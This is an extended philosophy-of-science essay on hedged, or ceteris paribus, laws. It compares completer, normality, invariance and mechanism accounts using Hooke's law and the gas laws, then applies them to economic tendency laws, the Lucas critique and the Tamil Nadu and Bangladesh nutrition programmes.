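Shared practice can extend to some new cases. Lange's example is the law of definite proportions, which states that any chemical compound contains its elements in fixed proportions by mass. Ruby is an exception, because chromium atoms randomly replace some of its aluminium atoms, and the amount of chromium per unit of oxygen can differ fivefold between samples. Polyoxyethylene is another, because its chain-like molecules vary in length. The law's hedge could therefore be "unless the compound is like ruby or like polyoxyethylene or something like that".

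DNA does not quite fit either model. It comes as separate molecules, unlike ruby, and its repeated units differ from one another, unlike those of polyoxyethylene. But some of its units can take each other's place, as atoms do in ruby, and its molecules vary in length. A chemist who had never considered DNA would have good reasons to treat it as an exception of the same general kind without first measuring its proportions.

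Isotopes, which are atoms of the same element with different masses, are a harder case. Hydrogen makes up about 11 per cent of the mass of ordinary water but about 20 per cent of the mass of heavy water, whose hydrogen atoms are twice as heavy. Lange says the hedge does not cover such variations. The chemists who established the law around 1800 knew nothing about isotopes, and their shared understanding did not settle how to treat them. Heavy water could have counted as an exception to the law, a different compound, or a reason to restate the law in terms of numbers of atoms.

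Lange can reply that to discover a hedged law, scientists need to know only the disturbing factors that are common enough and large enough to matter for their purposes. The scientists who discovered Boyle's law did not know that forces between gas molecules cause slight departures from it. Only about one hydrogen atom in 6,400 in natural water is heavy, so chemists could safely ignore the heavy ones.

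Under this reply, a hedged law can no longer state that the result always occurs when the recognised disturbing factors are absent, because an unrecognised one may also prevent it. Lange accepts this and treats the law as a rule about what scientists may infer. The rule is good if its conclusions are close enough to the truth for the scientists' purposes. Earman and colleagues say that this account "might be exactly right" for hedged laws, although they reject it for fundamental physics. The two sides nearly agree here, since neither thinks that a hedged law describes an exceptionless regularity.

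Such a rule has content, because it can turn out to be unreliable. But its past success is evidence only about conditions similar to those in which people have used it. Lange points out that economists can ignore the possibility that a giant comet will destroy all life, and so keep a price from falling, because such impacts are so rare. They could not ignore it if astronomers saw one approaching. Likewise, a chemist who went to work at a heavy-water plant and kept using the figure of 11 per cent would get the wrong answer every day. Shared practice can help people classify a new kind of interference once they notice it, but it does not ensure that they will notice it before relying on the rule.

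## Completer, normality and invariance accounts of hedged laws

Lange's account of hedged laws relies on scientists' shared sense of what counts as interference. Other philosophers have looked for a meaning for the hedge that depends less on what scientists already know. We can test their proposals on Hooke's law. A satisfactory account should accept that, other things being equal, a load of 5 newtons stretches the example spring by 5 cm, even though some springs are jammed or overheated, and it should reject the claim that the same load stretches the spring by 8 cm.

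### Fodor's missing conditions

Fodor thought that neurologists, biochemists or, at worst, physicists could explain the exceptions that psychologists could not, such as when a small stroke stops a person from acting on her desires.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the definitions Fodor built on this idea. A mental state such as thirst may correspond to different physical states in different people, and Fodor called each of these a realizer of thirst. Take a law that As are Bs, other things being equal, and let R be a realizer of A. A completer is a further condition C such that

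- R and C together guarantee B,
- R alone does not guarantee B, and
- C alone does not guarantee B.

On the simplest proposal, the hedged law is true if every realizer of A has a completer. For Hooke's law, a realizer would be the physical state of a particular spring carrying 5 newtons. Its completer might be that the spring is at 20 °C and nothing else is pushing or pulling on it.

But completers are too easy to find. The 8 cm law also has one, namely that the spring is at 20 °C, somebody is also pulling it down with a steady 3 newtons, and nothing else is touching it. Neither the load nor this extra pull is enough to stretch the spring 8 cm, but together they guarantee it. Woodward made a similar objection in 2002, showing that on Fodor's account and several others, charged particles accelerate at *n* metres per second per second, other things being equal, for any value of *n*.

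Fodor was more worried that some realizers might have no completer. Schiffer had argued that thirst could take so many physical forms that some of them would probably never lead to drinking, whatever conditions one added. Fodor therefore allowed a realizer to lack a completer for one law if it had completers for many other laws about the same mental state. Mott replied in 1992 that this would make it a law that thirsty people eat salt, other things being equal. The realizers of thirst presumably lack completers for eating salt, but they have completers for many genuine laws about thirst.

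Earman and Roberts describe a repair by Arnold Silverberg, who required that sufficiently many other realizers of thirst have completers for the law in question. Silverberg was not satisfied, because "sufficiently many" seems as vague as "other things being equal". The repair also seems to have a simpler problem. Suppose somebody offers a glass of water to anyone who eats a spoonful of salt. Thirsty people may well accept, and people who are not thirsty will not. The offer, together with whatever else it takes for thirsty people to accept, is then a completer for the law about salt, and the repair does not exclude it.

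Kowalenko (2014), in *Ceteris Paribus-Laws*, instead takes a hedged law's missing conditions from the evidence for it. For example, three studies found that smoking during pregnancy impairs babies' breathing. The researchers measured the time a baby's outward breath took to reach its fastest flow, as a fraction of the breath's total duration. A low fraction suggests obstructed airways. In one study, the average was 0.049 lower for babies whose mothers smoked more than ten cigarettes a day. The researchers used regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant in the calculation. Kowalenko takes "other things being equal" to refer to the factors held constant.

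This makes the hedge definite, but its meaning then varies from study to study. One team controlled for family income and the mother's education, and another for social class and ethnic group. The result is also an average, so a baby could meet all the conditions and still breathe normally. The conditions therefore fail to guarantee the result, which a completer is supposed to do.

### Why round things conduct electricity

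Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey proposed in 1995 that whoever asserts a hedged law, like someone writing a cheque, makes a promise, in this case to explain each exception that turns up without having listed the exceptions in advance. To prevent empty excuses, they required the explanation to cite something that also explains another fact. For example, if a loaded spring does not stretch, one may cite a nail that also explains a scratch on the coil, but not a mysterious influence whose only known effect is to stop this spring from stretching.

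More precisely, they held that "other things being equal, As are Bs" is true and not empty if

1. A and B are the sort of properties that can appear in laws,
2. every A is either a B or has an independent explanation of why it is not, and
3. in at least one case, either the law helps to explain why something is a B or there is an independent explanation of why it is not.

Earman and Roberts showed that "all spherical bodies conduct electricity" passes this test. A glass marble is spherical but does not conduct. Its molecular structure explains why, and also explains some of its thermal properties, so the explanation is independent. The same kind of explanation is available for balls of rubber, wood and wax. The marble also satisfies the third condition, because an explained exception can meet that condition even if the law plays no role.

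The opposite law, that spherical bodies do not conduct electricity, also passes. Its exceptions include copper balls, and the structure of copper explains both why they conduct electricity and why they conduct heat well.

Schurz proved a general result that explains why both laws pass. On Pietroski and Rey's definition, a hedged law that As are Bs amounts to little more than this: for every A, there is some independently identifiable condition C that the A meets, such that either

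all things that are both A and C are B, or

all things that are both A and C are not B.

In other words, something determines whether each sphere conducts. That is true, but it gives no reason to think that being spherical is relevant. Likewise, something determines whether a loaded spring stretches 5 cm, and something determines whether it stretches 8 cm, so both spring laws count as true. Schurz gave the example that a person who looks to the right will see a kangaroo, other things being equal.

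The definition is also too strict where chance is involved. About three quarters of caesium-137 atoms decay within 60 years. Physicists know of nothing that distinguishes the remaining quarter beforehand, so no one can give the explanation that Pietroski and Rey promise for these exceptions.

The obvious remedy is to require A to be relevant to B. Earman and Roberts doubt that anyone can explain this kind of relevance without relying on the idea of a hedged law, but this seems too strong, because one can test relevance by experiment. A copper ball still conducts after someone hammers it into a cube, whereas a spring gets shorter when someone removes its load. The invariance account builds on this idea.

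### What normally happens

Completer accounts also set no limit on how common exceptions can be. Because every cloud has a cause, these accounts can count "other things being equal, there are no clouds in the sky" as true. Defenders of normality accounts reject such laws because in most places the sky is not normally cloudless.

Schurz (2001), in *What is 'Normal'?*, defends the normality account for laws in biology, psychology and the social sciences. His "normic" laws have the form "if A, then normally B". He argues that such laws imply that most As are Bs, which researchers can test by counting how many As are Bs.

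That implication needs an argument, because "normal" can also mean "as it should be", and things can mostly fail to be as they should. Schurz argues from evolution. Living things stay alive only while certain conditions hold inside them, such as the right temperature and enough oxygen. Selection has given them mechanisms that correct disturbances, such as sweating, which cools the body when it overheats. These mechanisms sometimes fail, which is why the laws have exceptions. But they cannot fail most of the time, because organisms whose mechanisms usually failed would have died out. Schurz extends the argument to products of cultural evolution, such as cars, which normally start when someone turns the ignition key.

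Schurz also uses this to distinguish normic laws from idealizations in physics. Normal birds exist, unlike ideal planets. A physicist can get closer to an ideal planet by removing disturbances, but there is no comparable way to get from a real bird to an ideal one, because a bird's ability to fly depends on its complicated parts.

The argument works well for conditions that an organism needs all the time, but less well for some other functions. Strevens (2012), in *"Ceteris Paribus" Hedges*, mentions the claim that sperm fertilize eggs. Almost no individual sperm does so, although that is their function, and a species can survive as long as a few succeed. Selection therefore supports the step from "normally" to "mostly" only where frequent failure would be fatal, or at least very harmful.

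In the workshop where one spring in ten is jammed, the normic version of Hooke's law is true, because a load of 5 newtons normally stretches these springs by 5 cm. The 8 cm law is false, as it should be. But if careless storage jammed six springs in ten, the 5 cm law would become false too, even though the metal had not changed. Schurz does not intend normic laws to replace physics, so this example is mainly a reason not to use them for purposes they do not suit.

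Earman and Roberts suggest a related reading, on which a hedged generalization must hold in an important class of cases and it must be impossible to produce violations systematically with the techniques of the science concerned. A child can systematically produce violations for springs by jamming them with nails. So on this reading, "5 newtons stretch the spring by 5 cm" is not true, even with a hedge, unless it explicitly excludes jams.

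### Ranking the exceptions

Wolfgang Spohn replaces frequencies with degrees of belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his account ranks possible situations by how exceptional they are. The most normal have rank 0, exceptions have rank 1, exceptions to those exceptions have rank 2, and so on. A hedged law holds if it is true in every situation of rank 0.

The spring might have the following ranking:

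| Rank | Situation | Result of a 5-newton load |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The spring is free and at room temperature | It stretches 5 cm |
| 1 | A nail jams the coils | It does not stretch |
| 2 | A nail jams the coils but snaps under the load | It stretches 5 cm |

Spohn uses Hooke's law as an example, and thinks it holds for carefully made springs handled with the usual care. Physicists have identified most of the conditions it needs, though he leaves open whether they have identified all of them. A rational person expects the remaining conditions to hold, or at least does not rule them out.

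Adding "in situations of rank 0" would make the law strict, but it may be impossible to describe those situations in words, or to do so without mentioning that the law holds there. As with Lange's disturbing factors, anyone who gives a situation a high rank therefore needs reasons that do not depend on whether the spring stretched, such as the fact that nails rarely get into springs.

### Withdrawing a conclusion

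Normality accounts need different rules of inference from those of ordinary deductive logic. Suppose someone knows that birds normally can fly and that the animal in her garden is a bird. She may reasonably conclude that it can fly. If she then learns that its wing is broken and that birds with broken wings normally cannot fly, she should withdraw her conclusion, although both of her original premises are still true.

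In deductive logic, a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows after one adds more. Logicians call such reasoning monotonic, and reasoning like the bird watcher's non-monotonic.

An example shows why the premises do not contradict each other. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 birds can fly, and that 20 of the 1,000 have broken wings and cannot. The chance that a bird can fly is 95 per cent for someone who knows only that it is a bird, but zero for someone who also knows that its wing is broken.

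Adding a condition to a normality claim sometimes leaves it true. If birds normally fly and normally have feathers, then feathered birds normally fly. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 birds cannot fly and 980 have feathers. Then at least 930 of the 980 feathered birds, or about 94.9 per cent, can fly. The same calculation gives no useful limit for birds with broken wings, because there are so few of them that they could all be among the 50 that cannot fly.

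Logicians have worked out a system of rules for such inferences, and both Schurz's high probabilities and Spohn's rankings lead to it. The two accounts therefore agree about how to reason with hedged laws, even though Schurz bases them on frequencies in the world and Spohn on a person's beliefs.

The rules still depend on someone supplying the right premises. A person who has not noticed the broken wing will conclude, without any error in reasoning, that the bird can fly.

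### What would happen under an intervention

Woodward starts from a different question, which is whether a relationship would continue to hold if something changed one of its variables in the right way. He calls such a change an intervention. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether changing X changes Y. An intervention on X must then meet four conditions:

- It changes the value of X, and nothing else is responsible for that change.
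- According to the generalization under test, the change in X should change Y.
- The intervention affects Y, if at all, only through X, and leaves the effects of Y's other causes as they were.
- It is not correlated with other causes of Y, apart from those that lie on the path through X.

The example of a barometer shows why these conditions matter. A fall in atmospheric pressure both lowers the reading and brings a storm, so low readings and storms go together. Suppose someone repeatedly uses a random number generator to choose a high or low reading, then nails the dial there. This is an intervention on the reading, and it doesn't affect the weather. Lowering the reading by lowering the atmospheric pressure would not be an intervention, because the pressure affects storms directly. A natural event can also be an intervention if it meets all four conditions.

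The definition uses causal terms, so it cannot explain causation to someone who has no grasp of it. Woodward accepts this, but points out that the definition assumes only facts about other causes, not the causal link between X and Y that the researcher wants to test.

A generalization is invariant if it continues to hold under some interventions of this kind. Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock require only that it correctly relate at least two values of X to Y, where an intervention changes X from one value to the other. In *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, Hitchcock and Woodward (2003) add that the range of invariance can be wider or narrower, and that a wider range generally allows deeper explanations.

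### The range of a gas law

The ideal gas law illustrates such a range. For one mole of gas it is

P = RT / V,

where P is the pressure, V the volume, T the absolute temperature and R a constant. One mole of carbon dioxide (44 grams) in a rigid 25-litre tank at 30 °C has a pressure of about 101 kilopascals, roughly that of the atmosphere. If a heater warms it to 40 °C, the law gives 104 kilopascals, which is very nearly right. That is enough for minimal invariance.

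Suppose an experimenter now keeps the gas at 30 °C and changes its volume with a piston. She has to move the piston slowly. Quick compression also heats the gas, and the heating would raise the pressure by a second route. The van der Waals equation allows for the size of the molecules and the attraction between them:

P = RT / (V − b) − a / V²,

where a and b are constants for the gas. The two equations give the following pressures, in kilopascals:

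| Volume (litres) | Ideal gas law | Van der Waals | Actual (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 101 | 100 | 100 |
| 2.5 | 1,010 | 970 | 960 |
| 0.25 | 10,100 | 6,300 | 6,100 |
| 0.05 | 50,000 | 198,000 | 19,000 |

If the experimenter can tolerate an error of about 1 per cent, the ideal gas law is invariant for carbon dioxide down to roughly 10 litres. With a tolerance of 5 per cent, the limit is between 2 and 3 litres for the ideal law but below a quarter of a litre for the van der Waals equation. This is what Hitchcock and Woodward mean when they call the van der Waals equation invariant under a wider range of interventions. Outside that range, however, it can be less accurate than the ideal law, as it is at 0.05 litres, where the carbon dioxide is a liquid.

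Hooke's law fits this account. Each added newton stretches the example spring by 1 cm, up to the elastic limit. Jammed springs do not refute the law, because it can be invariant for one spring and fail for another. The 8 cm law fails because a 5-newton weight does not stretch the spring by 8 cm. The claim that round things conduct because they are round also fails, since changing a ball's shape does not change whether it conducts.

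Heating a spring changes its temperature, a background condition that Hooke's law does not mention. Hitchcock and Woodward recommend adding such conditions to the law as variables. For the spring, this means replacing the fixed stiffness with one that depends on temperature, k(T). Similarly, Galileo's law of falling bodies works near the Earth's surface but not on Mars, while Newton's laws give the right result in both places because they include the planet's mass and radius.

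Requiring a formula to be correct for only two values is a weak test, since it could match them by luck. Hitchcock and Woodward describe a contorted version of Galileo's law that gives the right answer at a few chosen heights and a wrong one at every height in between. They compare it to a broken watch, which is right twice a day, and suggest requiring a law to hold for all values close to the actual value.

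Even a law that meets this stronger condition may be fragile. They discuss an equation that relates a plant's height to the total water and fertilizer it receives. The equation might be accurate if the gardener waters the plant regularly, but it would fail if all the water came on the last day of the growing season. One would then have to replace the total with the amount for each week. Researchers can learn from the account what to look for when a law breaks down, but they have to discover the range for themselves.

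### Lange's stable sets

Lange also distinguishes laws by the suppositions under which they would still hold, but he applies this test to a whole set of statements at once. In *Who's Afraid of Ceteris-Paribus Laws?*, he calls a set stable if all its members would still hold under every supposition logically consistent with all of them. This test does not require deciding beforehand which statements are laws.

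Lange's stability requirement excludes accidents. Suppose that all the wires on a table happen to be copper and all the pears on a tree happen to be ripe, and take a set that includes the first fact but not the second. The supposition that either some wire had not been copper or some pear had not been ripe is consistent with everything in the set. But there is no reason to think that, in that case, all the wires would still have been copper and only the pears would have been different. The set is therefore not stable. Lange argues that the same problem affects any set that contains some but not all accidental truths, whereas the laws of physics form a stable set.

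For sciences with hedged laws, he relaxes the definition in two ways. The members need only be reliable enough for the science's purposes, and they need to survive only the suppositions relevant to that science. His example is the area law from island biogeography, S = cA^z. If z is 0.3, an island half the size of Montserrat but otherwise similar should have about 81 per cent as many species, since 0.5^0.3 ≈ 0.81. Biogeographers want to know this, but they do not need to know what would have happened if the Earth had no magnetic field, in which case there might have been no life on any island.

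Lange adds that if birds had organs that slightly weakened the pull of gravity, the area law would still have held but the law of gravitation would not. He concludes that biogeography could have a kind of necessity that does not come from physics, though he leaves open whether it has any laws.

Woodward and Hitchcock begin with a single successful intervention and ask how much further the relationship extends, whereas Lange begins with everything consistent with the laws and excludes whatever is irrelevant to the science in question. On Lange's account, an engineer who designs kitchen scales could count Hooke's law as stable even if it fails at 600 °C, because kitchen scales are not used at that temperature.

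This dependence on interests can limit a law's usefulness outside the field that studies it. The area law fails on islands where farmers breed chickens in crowded sheds, and such islands are not rare. Lange can exclude them because biogeographers study how species spread and survive without deliberate human intervention. But a conservation planner may have to deal with those islands, and the law's stability for biogeographers' purposes will not help her.

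### Hedges that refer to a mechanism

Strevens holds that the causal mechanism behind a law determines what its hedge means. He takes "other things being equal, Fs are Gs" to mean that F brings about G through a particular mechanism whenever the conditions for that mechanism's success hold. Those conditions must be enough to start the mechanism and to keep anything from interfering with it or undoing its effect. They resemble the shielding that Cartwright requires for a nomological machine.

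The people who state the law need not know what these conditions are. Strevens gives the example of biologists who believe that ravens are black, then find a population of grey ones and conclude that they were wrong. Decades later, they discover that an unfamiliar industrial pollutant had blocked the development of black feathers. Strevens thinks they would now say that the grey ravens had never been relevant, because the original claim was about the birds' natural colouring. The hedge had excluded the pollutant before anyone knew about it.

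Scientists can refer to a mechanism they don't understand by pointing to examples of its effects. In 1912 Henrietta Leavitt reported that certain stars in the Small Magellanic Cloud, a neighbouring galaxy, grew brighter and dimmer in a regular cycle, and that the brighter ones took longer. A later version of the relationship is

M = −2.81 log P − 1.43,

where P is the length of the cycle in days and M the star's absolute magnitude, a measure of its true brightness that is lower for brighter stars. A 10-day cycle gives a magnitude of about −4.2. Nobody then knew why the stars varied, but according to Strevens, Leavitt's claim was about whatever made those stars vary. When astronomers later found similar stars that did not fit, and learned that they varied for a different reason, they put them in a separate class.

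Such a law is not empty, because the mechanism might not do what the law states. Ravens, for example, could have turned out to be naturally grey. Strevens also discusses the claim, popular after the Second World War, that higher inflation goes with lower unemployment, but in the 1970s both rose. A mechanism that works as the claim describes exists only while people's expectations of inflation stay the same. Strevens still counts the claim as false, because economists meant it to describe the mechanisms at work in real post-war economies, where expectations could change.

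Sometimes there is no single mechanism to refer to. Diabetes raises blood sugar in at least two ways: the body may stop making insulin, or its cells may stop responding to it. Strevens thinks a hedged law about diabetes can still be useful. But the symptoms that Victorian doctors called "hysteria" had many unrelated causes. On his account, the claim that hysteria causes insomnia therefore lacked a complete meaning and could not even be false.

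For Hooke's law, the mechanism is the elastic stretching of the coils. A nail clearly interferes with it, but heat is harder to classify. A hot spring stretches in the same general way as a cold one, only further. One could say that heat interferes with the mechanism, or that the mechanism is working normally and the 5 cm law is false of hot springs. Strevens counts two cases as having the same mechanism if they have the same causal explanation, so whether heat interferes depends on how much detail an explanation of the stretch should include.

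Testing is also difficult. Strevens accepts that scientists may not know what their own hypothesis predicts about a particular case. When the biologists first saw the grey ravens, they had no way to tell whether the birds refuted the law or fell outside it. Earman and Roberts would presumably see this as the old problem in a new form. Strevens can answer that later research may settle the matter, as it does in his example, but that is little help to someone who has to act before then.

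### Conditions nobody has met

The accounts differ most in what they offer an engineer who wants to use the spring in a gas to which nobody has ever exposed this kind of steel. Fodor would tell her that some set of conditions guarantees the usual stretch, but not whether the gas is compatible with them. Pietroski and Rey would promise an explanation after the spring had failed. If she followed Kowalenko, she would treat the gas as irrelevant because it did not appear in any earlier analysis. Strevens would say that there is already a fact about whether the gas interferes, but that she does not know it.

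Normality accounts offer no information about the gas either. The finding that most springs stretch 5 cm comes from springs in air. Schurz's argument from selection has the same limit, because selection could only weed out birds that failed in the conditions their ancestors met. It gives no reason to expect that most birds could still fly after exposure to a new pollutant. The rules for non-monotonic reasoning still allow the engineer to conclude that the spring will stretch 5 cm, since she has no premise about the gas that would block this conclusion, but the absence of a known exception is not evidence that there is none.

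Woodward and Hitchcock's approach at least gives her a definite claim to test, that each additional newton will stretch the spring by another centimetre in the gas. She can hang a few springs in it, vary the load, and repeat the measurements over several weeks in case the gas slowly damages the steel. The results will support the law for the loads, temperatures and times she has tried. How far she can extrapolate depends on what else she knows about the steel. For example, the ideal gas law is accurate to about 1 per cent for carbon dioxide between 25 and 10 litres, but at a quarter of a litre it gives a pressure about 65 per cent too high.

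## Tendency laws in economics and social policy

Unlike the engineer, who can hang a few springs in the new gas before relying on them, economists can rarely test a law under new conditions. John Stuart Mill thought they could still find laws by studying one cause at a time. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he wrote that political economy treats people as if they only acquired and consumed wealth, and added that no economist had ever been absurd enough to think people were really like that.

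Laws found in this way state tendencies, meaning what a cause contributes whatever else is going on. In an 1836 essay on the method of economics, Mill argued that an apparent exception to such a law is really another law at work. A law that seems to hold in ninety-nine cases and fail in the hundredth may be one of two laws that operate in all hundred, with the second outweighing the first in only one. This argument applies Mill's composition of causes to markets. John Elliot Cairnes, a later economist, held that economic doctrines assert "not what will take place, but what would or what tends to take place".

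Alfred Marshall turned this into a working method. He compared disturbing causes to stray animals, which the economist shuts for a time "in a pound called Caeteris Paribus". Marshall accepted that these causes still operate, but the economist ignores them while working out a partial solution, then combines the partial solutions into a fuller one.

### A price that falls when demand rises

Suppose that at a price of P pounds per punnet, people in a town want to buy 100 − 10P thousand punnets of strawberries a week, and growers want to sell 20 + 10P thousand. The two amounts are equal when P is 4, so 60,000 punnets sell at £4 each. Then strawberries become fashionable, and buyers want 20,000 more at every price. If growers still want to sell the same amount as before at each price, as Marshall's ceteris paribus clause assumes, the price rises to £5.

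Suppose, however, that a good harvest in the same week adds 40,000 punnets to what growers will sell at every price. Now

120 − 10P = 60 + 10P,

and the price is £3. Demand has gone up and the price has gone down. Mill would say that the fashion still raised the price by £1, while the harvest lowered it by £2.

One can see why the two effects add by writing demand as a − bP and supply as c + dP. The price is then

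P = (a − c) / (b + d).

Adding 20 to a always raises the price by 20/(b + d), or £1, however the harvest changes c. But some causes change b or d instead. If growers have only 60,000 ripe punnets and cannot pick more at any price, d is zero, and the same fashion raises the price from £4 to £6. If the law forbids charging more than £4, the price stays at £4 and the shops are 20,000 punnets short. So Marshall's last step, combining the partial solutions, can go wrong when causes interact, just as it can with flows of heat and matter.

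### When to accept an inexact law

The philosopher Daniel Hausman took up Mill's approach in *The Inexact and Separate Science of Economics* (1992) and asked when economists may accept a law whose hedge they cannot fully spell out. Hausman gave four conditions:

- Lawlikeness: the generalization is the sort of statement that could be a law, and not an accident like the one about gold spheres.
- Reliability: within some range of cases, and after allowing for specific disturbances, it is nearly always right.
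- Refinability: adding specific qualifications makes it more reliable, or reliable in more cases.
- Excusability: when it fails, economists can usually say which disturbance was responsible.

The law that higher demand raises the price meets these conditions fairly well. Adding "if the harvest is the same" makes it more reliable, and when the price doesn't rise, a good harvest is a legitimate excuse that anyone can check by counting strawberries. The claim that white substances are safe to eat also meets the excusability condition, but it fails the reliability condition.

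Critics influenced by Karl Popper, among them the economist Mark Blaug, complained that economists cite disturbing causes to protect their theories from refutation. Hausman answered that after a failed prediction it is reasonable to blame the least certain premise, which in a real market is usually the assumption that nothing else has changed. Astronomers reasoned in much the same way when they attributed Uranus's departures from its predicted orbit to an undiscovered planet rather than to an error in Newton's laws.

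The answer is fair, but if the assumption about other causes is always the weakest premise, market data can hardly ever count against the law, and the evidence has to come from better-controlled conditions. In the early 1970s, psychologists found that many people would choose a likely small prize over an unlikely large one, yet ask a higher price for giving up the large one. This conflicts with economists' assumption that people have consistent preferences. Economists repeated the experiments to rule out possible disturbances, and the effect remained. Hausman thought that many of them were then too reluctant to look to psychology for a better theory.

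### Why an economy is hard to shield

Nobody can shield a market the way the designers of Gravity Probe B shielded their gyroscopes, because weather, wars, fashions and other markets all affect it. Subtracting the disturbances is also harder than it was for the laser-tracked satellites, because economists seldom have an independent measure of the size of each disturbance.

Economic laws also face a difficulty that the law of springs does not, because people change what they do when they learn of a policy. The Phillips curve is the standard example. In 1958 the economist A. W. Phillips reported that, over nearly a century, British wages had risen faster when unemployment was low. In the 1960s, many economists took this to mean that a government could reduce unemployment by accepting some extra inflation. Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps warned later in the decade that the relationship would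 shift if governments tried to exploit it.

A simplified version of their argument uses the equation

inflation = expected inflation + (5 − u),

where u is the percentage of workers who are unemployed. As long as everyone expects 2 per cent inflation, the data will fit "inflation = 7 − u" perfectly, and it will look as if 4 per cent inflation brings unemployment down from 5 per cent to 3. At first it does, because employers are paying wages that workers agreed to when they expected lower prices. Once people expect 4 per cent, however, inflation of 4 per cent goes with unemployment of 5 per cent again. To keep unemployment at 3 per cent, the government needs inflation of 6 per cent, then 8. If it gives up when people expect 6 per cent and brings inflation down to 4, unemployment rises to 7 per cent. Both figures are then higher than they were at the start.

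In the United States, unemployment was 3.5 per cent in 1969 and prices rose by about 5.5 per cent. In 1975 the figures were 8.5 and 9 per cent. A steep rise in the price of oil contributed, and Mill could have called that an ordinary disturbing cause. The change in expectations was different because the policy itself partly caused it.

Robert Lucas generalized the point in 1976, in what economists call the Lucas critique. Statistical models of an economy estimate how people behaved under past policies. That behaviour depends partly on what people expect the government to do, so a new policy can change the coefficients that economists are using to predict its effects. A model may therefore forecast well while policy stays the same but poorly when the government changes it. In Woodward's terms, the estimated relationship is not invariant under the intervention the government is considering.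 Lucas wanted economists to build their models on things that policy does not change, such as people's tastes and the available technology. That is a sensible aim, but economists still have to find out whether a given policy leaves those things unchanged.

### From Tamil Nadu to Bangladesh

A policy that succeeds in one place can also fail in another because families in the two places work differently. Pemberton and Cartwright describe a nutrition programme that gave mothers financial help and taught them about food. It succeeded in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu but failed when officials copied it in Bangladesh. They regard a family as a nomological machine that determines, among other things, what its children eat.

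The World Bank's *Impact Evaluation Report India Tamil Nadu Integrated Nutrition Project* (1994) describes a project in which local women at some 9,000 village centres weighed children aged 6 to 36 months once a month, from the early 1980s until 1989. The women gave extra food to children who were severely malnourished or gaining too little weight, and advised the mothers. The project also paid for health care, but delivered much of it poorly.

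The evaluators compared children's weights recorded at a sample of centres in 1982, 1986 and 1990. They counted a child as malnourished if its weight was less than 75 per cent of the reference figure for its age. Between the programme's arrival and 1990, the share of malnourished children fell by 14 to 21 percentage points, depending on the group of districts.

The evaluators had to rely on rougher comparisons because the villages had not been chosen at random and there were no proper control areas. In a separate survey, malnutrition fell by an average of 1.4 points a year in five districts with the programme and 0.7 points in three without it. After also allowing for rising incomes, the evaluators credited half to three quarters of the improvement to this and other nutrition programmes in the same areas. Heaver (2002), in *India's Tamil Nadu Nutrition Program*, called the Tamil Nadu programme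 one of very few to have reduced malnutrition on a large scale. But Howard White, an evaluator who later studied the Bangladesh project, wrote in *Theory-Based Impact Evaluation* (2009) that no study of the Tamil Nadu programme had been rigorous by modern standards.

The Bangladesh project followed the same model. It reached its first villages in 1996 and eventually covered 59 of the country's 480 sub-districts. Its own monitoring showed a large fall in severe malnutrition, but rice was getting cheaper, incomes were rising, and children were becoming better nourished across the country. The World Bank's *Project Performance Assessment Report Bangladesh Integrated Nutrition Project* (2005) therefore compares several studies that had control areas. The charity Save the Children and Bangladesh's planning ministry each carried out one. For a third, the Bank's evaluators matched project areas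 with similar areas from a national survey.

| Study | Severe malnutrition | Moderate malnutrition |
|---|---|---|
| Save the Children, 2002 | 11% with the project, 12% without | 35% with, 36% without |
| Planning ministry, 2004 | 14% in both | 13% in both |
| Matched comparison, end of project | 0.2 points lower with the project | 1.2 points lower |

The project had aimed to cut severe malnutrition by 40 per cent and moderate malnutrition by 25 per cent. It fell far short, although the most malnourished children did gain weight when they received the extra food. Levinson and Rohde (2005) complained that a critical article by Hossain and colleagues had used flawed data to give a biased picture of the project. But the ministry's separate survey also found no benefit, so flaws in one dataset would not explain the overall result.

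### Who decides what a child eats

Pemberton and Cartwright argue that teaching mothers achieved little because, in Bangladesh, men do the shopping and the mother-in-law controls the family's money and food buying. White's evidence supports part of this. Women in rural Bangladesh do not go to market, and a mother-in-law who lives with the family runs the women's side of the household. One group of women told investigators that they might follow the advice once their mothers-in-law had died. A sizeable minority of mothers live with their mothers-in-law, but most do not, so the mother-in-law's influence cannot be the whole explanation.

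Food that reached the family also often failed to add to the pregnant woman's diet. Of the women who received extra food during pregnancy, 32 per cent shared it with someone else, and many others ate no more than usual because it replaced part of their normal diet. White and Masset (2007), in *Assessing interventions to improve child nutrition*, found that the advice changed women's knowledge more than their behaviour. For example, 94 per cent of women in project areas knew that they should avoid hard work during pregnancy, but only 53 per cent avoided it.

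The World Bank's reviewers, led by White, put more weight on poor implementation and on mothers' lack of money and time. About 70 per cent of the children who qualified for extra food did not get it. When the reviewers showed sample growth charts to ten village workers, none could identify the child who was growing adequately. The workers in Tamil Nadu had received 60 days of training before they started and regular refresher courses afterwards. Anna Taylor, who wrote Save the Children's report on projects in Bangladesh and two other countries, also thought too many mothers were too poor to act on what they had learned, according to the Mail & Guardian.

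If the project taught the wrong people, it should have taught husbands and mothers-in-law as well. If families could not afford better food, teaching more of them would have done little. Simulations in the World Bank's *Maintaining Momentum to 2015* suggest that a rice ration would have saved lives at half the cost. If the workers could not read the charts, Bangladesh never had a working version of the Tamil Nadu programme, so the case is weaker evidence that the programme depended on how Indian families share out food. The studies give some support to all three explanations, so mothers-in-law did matter, but Pemberton and Cartwright overstate their role.

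### What a randomized trial would have added

Pemberton and Cartwright use the case to warn against relying on randomized trials. The Tamil Nadu evaluation was not one, but the warning still applies. If officials had randomly chosen which villages in Tamil Nadu got the programme, they would have had a good estimate of its average effect there. But, as with the workshop's springs, the estimate would have applied only to that population, with its particular mix of families.

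To take invented numbers, suppose that teaching mothers cuts malnutrition by 10 percentage points in households where the mother decides what the children eat, and does nothing in other households. If mothers decide in 80 per cent of households, a perfect trial will find an effect of 8 points. In a country where they decide in 20 per cent, the same programme will achieve 2. In general,

effect in the new place = sum of (effect in each kind of household × that kind's share of households there).

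To use this formula, researchers need separate results for each kind of household and a survey of how common each kind is in the new place. They must also assume that the effect within each kind is the same in both places, which will be false if they have overlooked something else that matters, such as the training of the workers. This assumption is a proviso like the astronomers', and randomizing the original trial does not support it.

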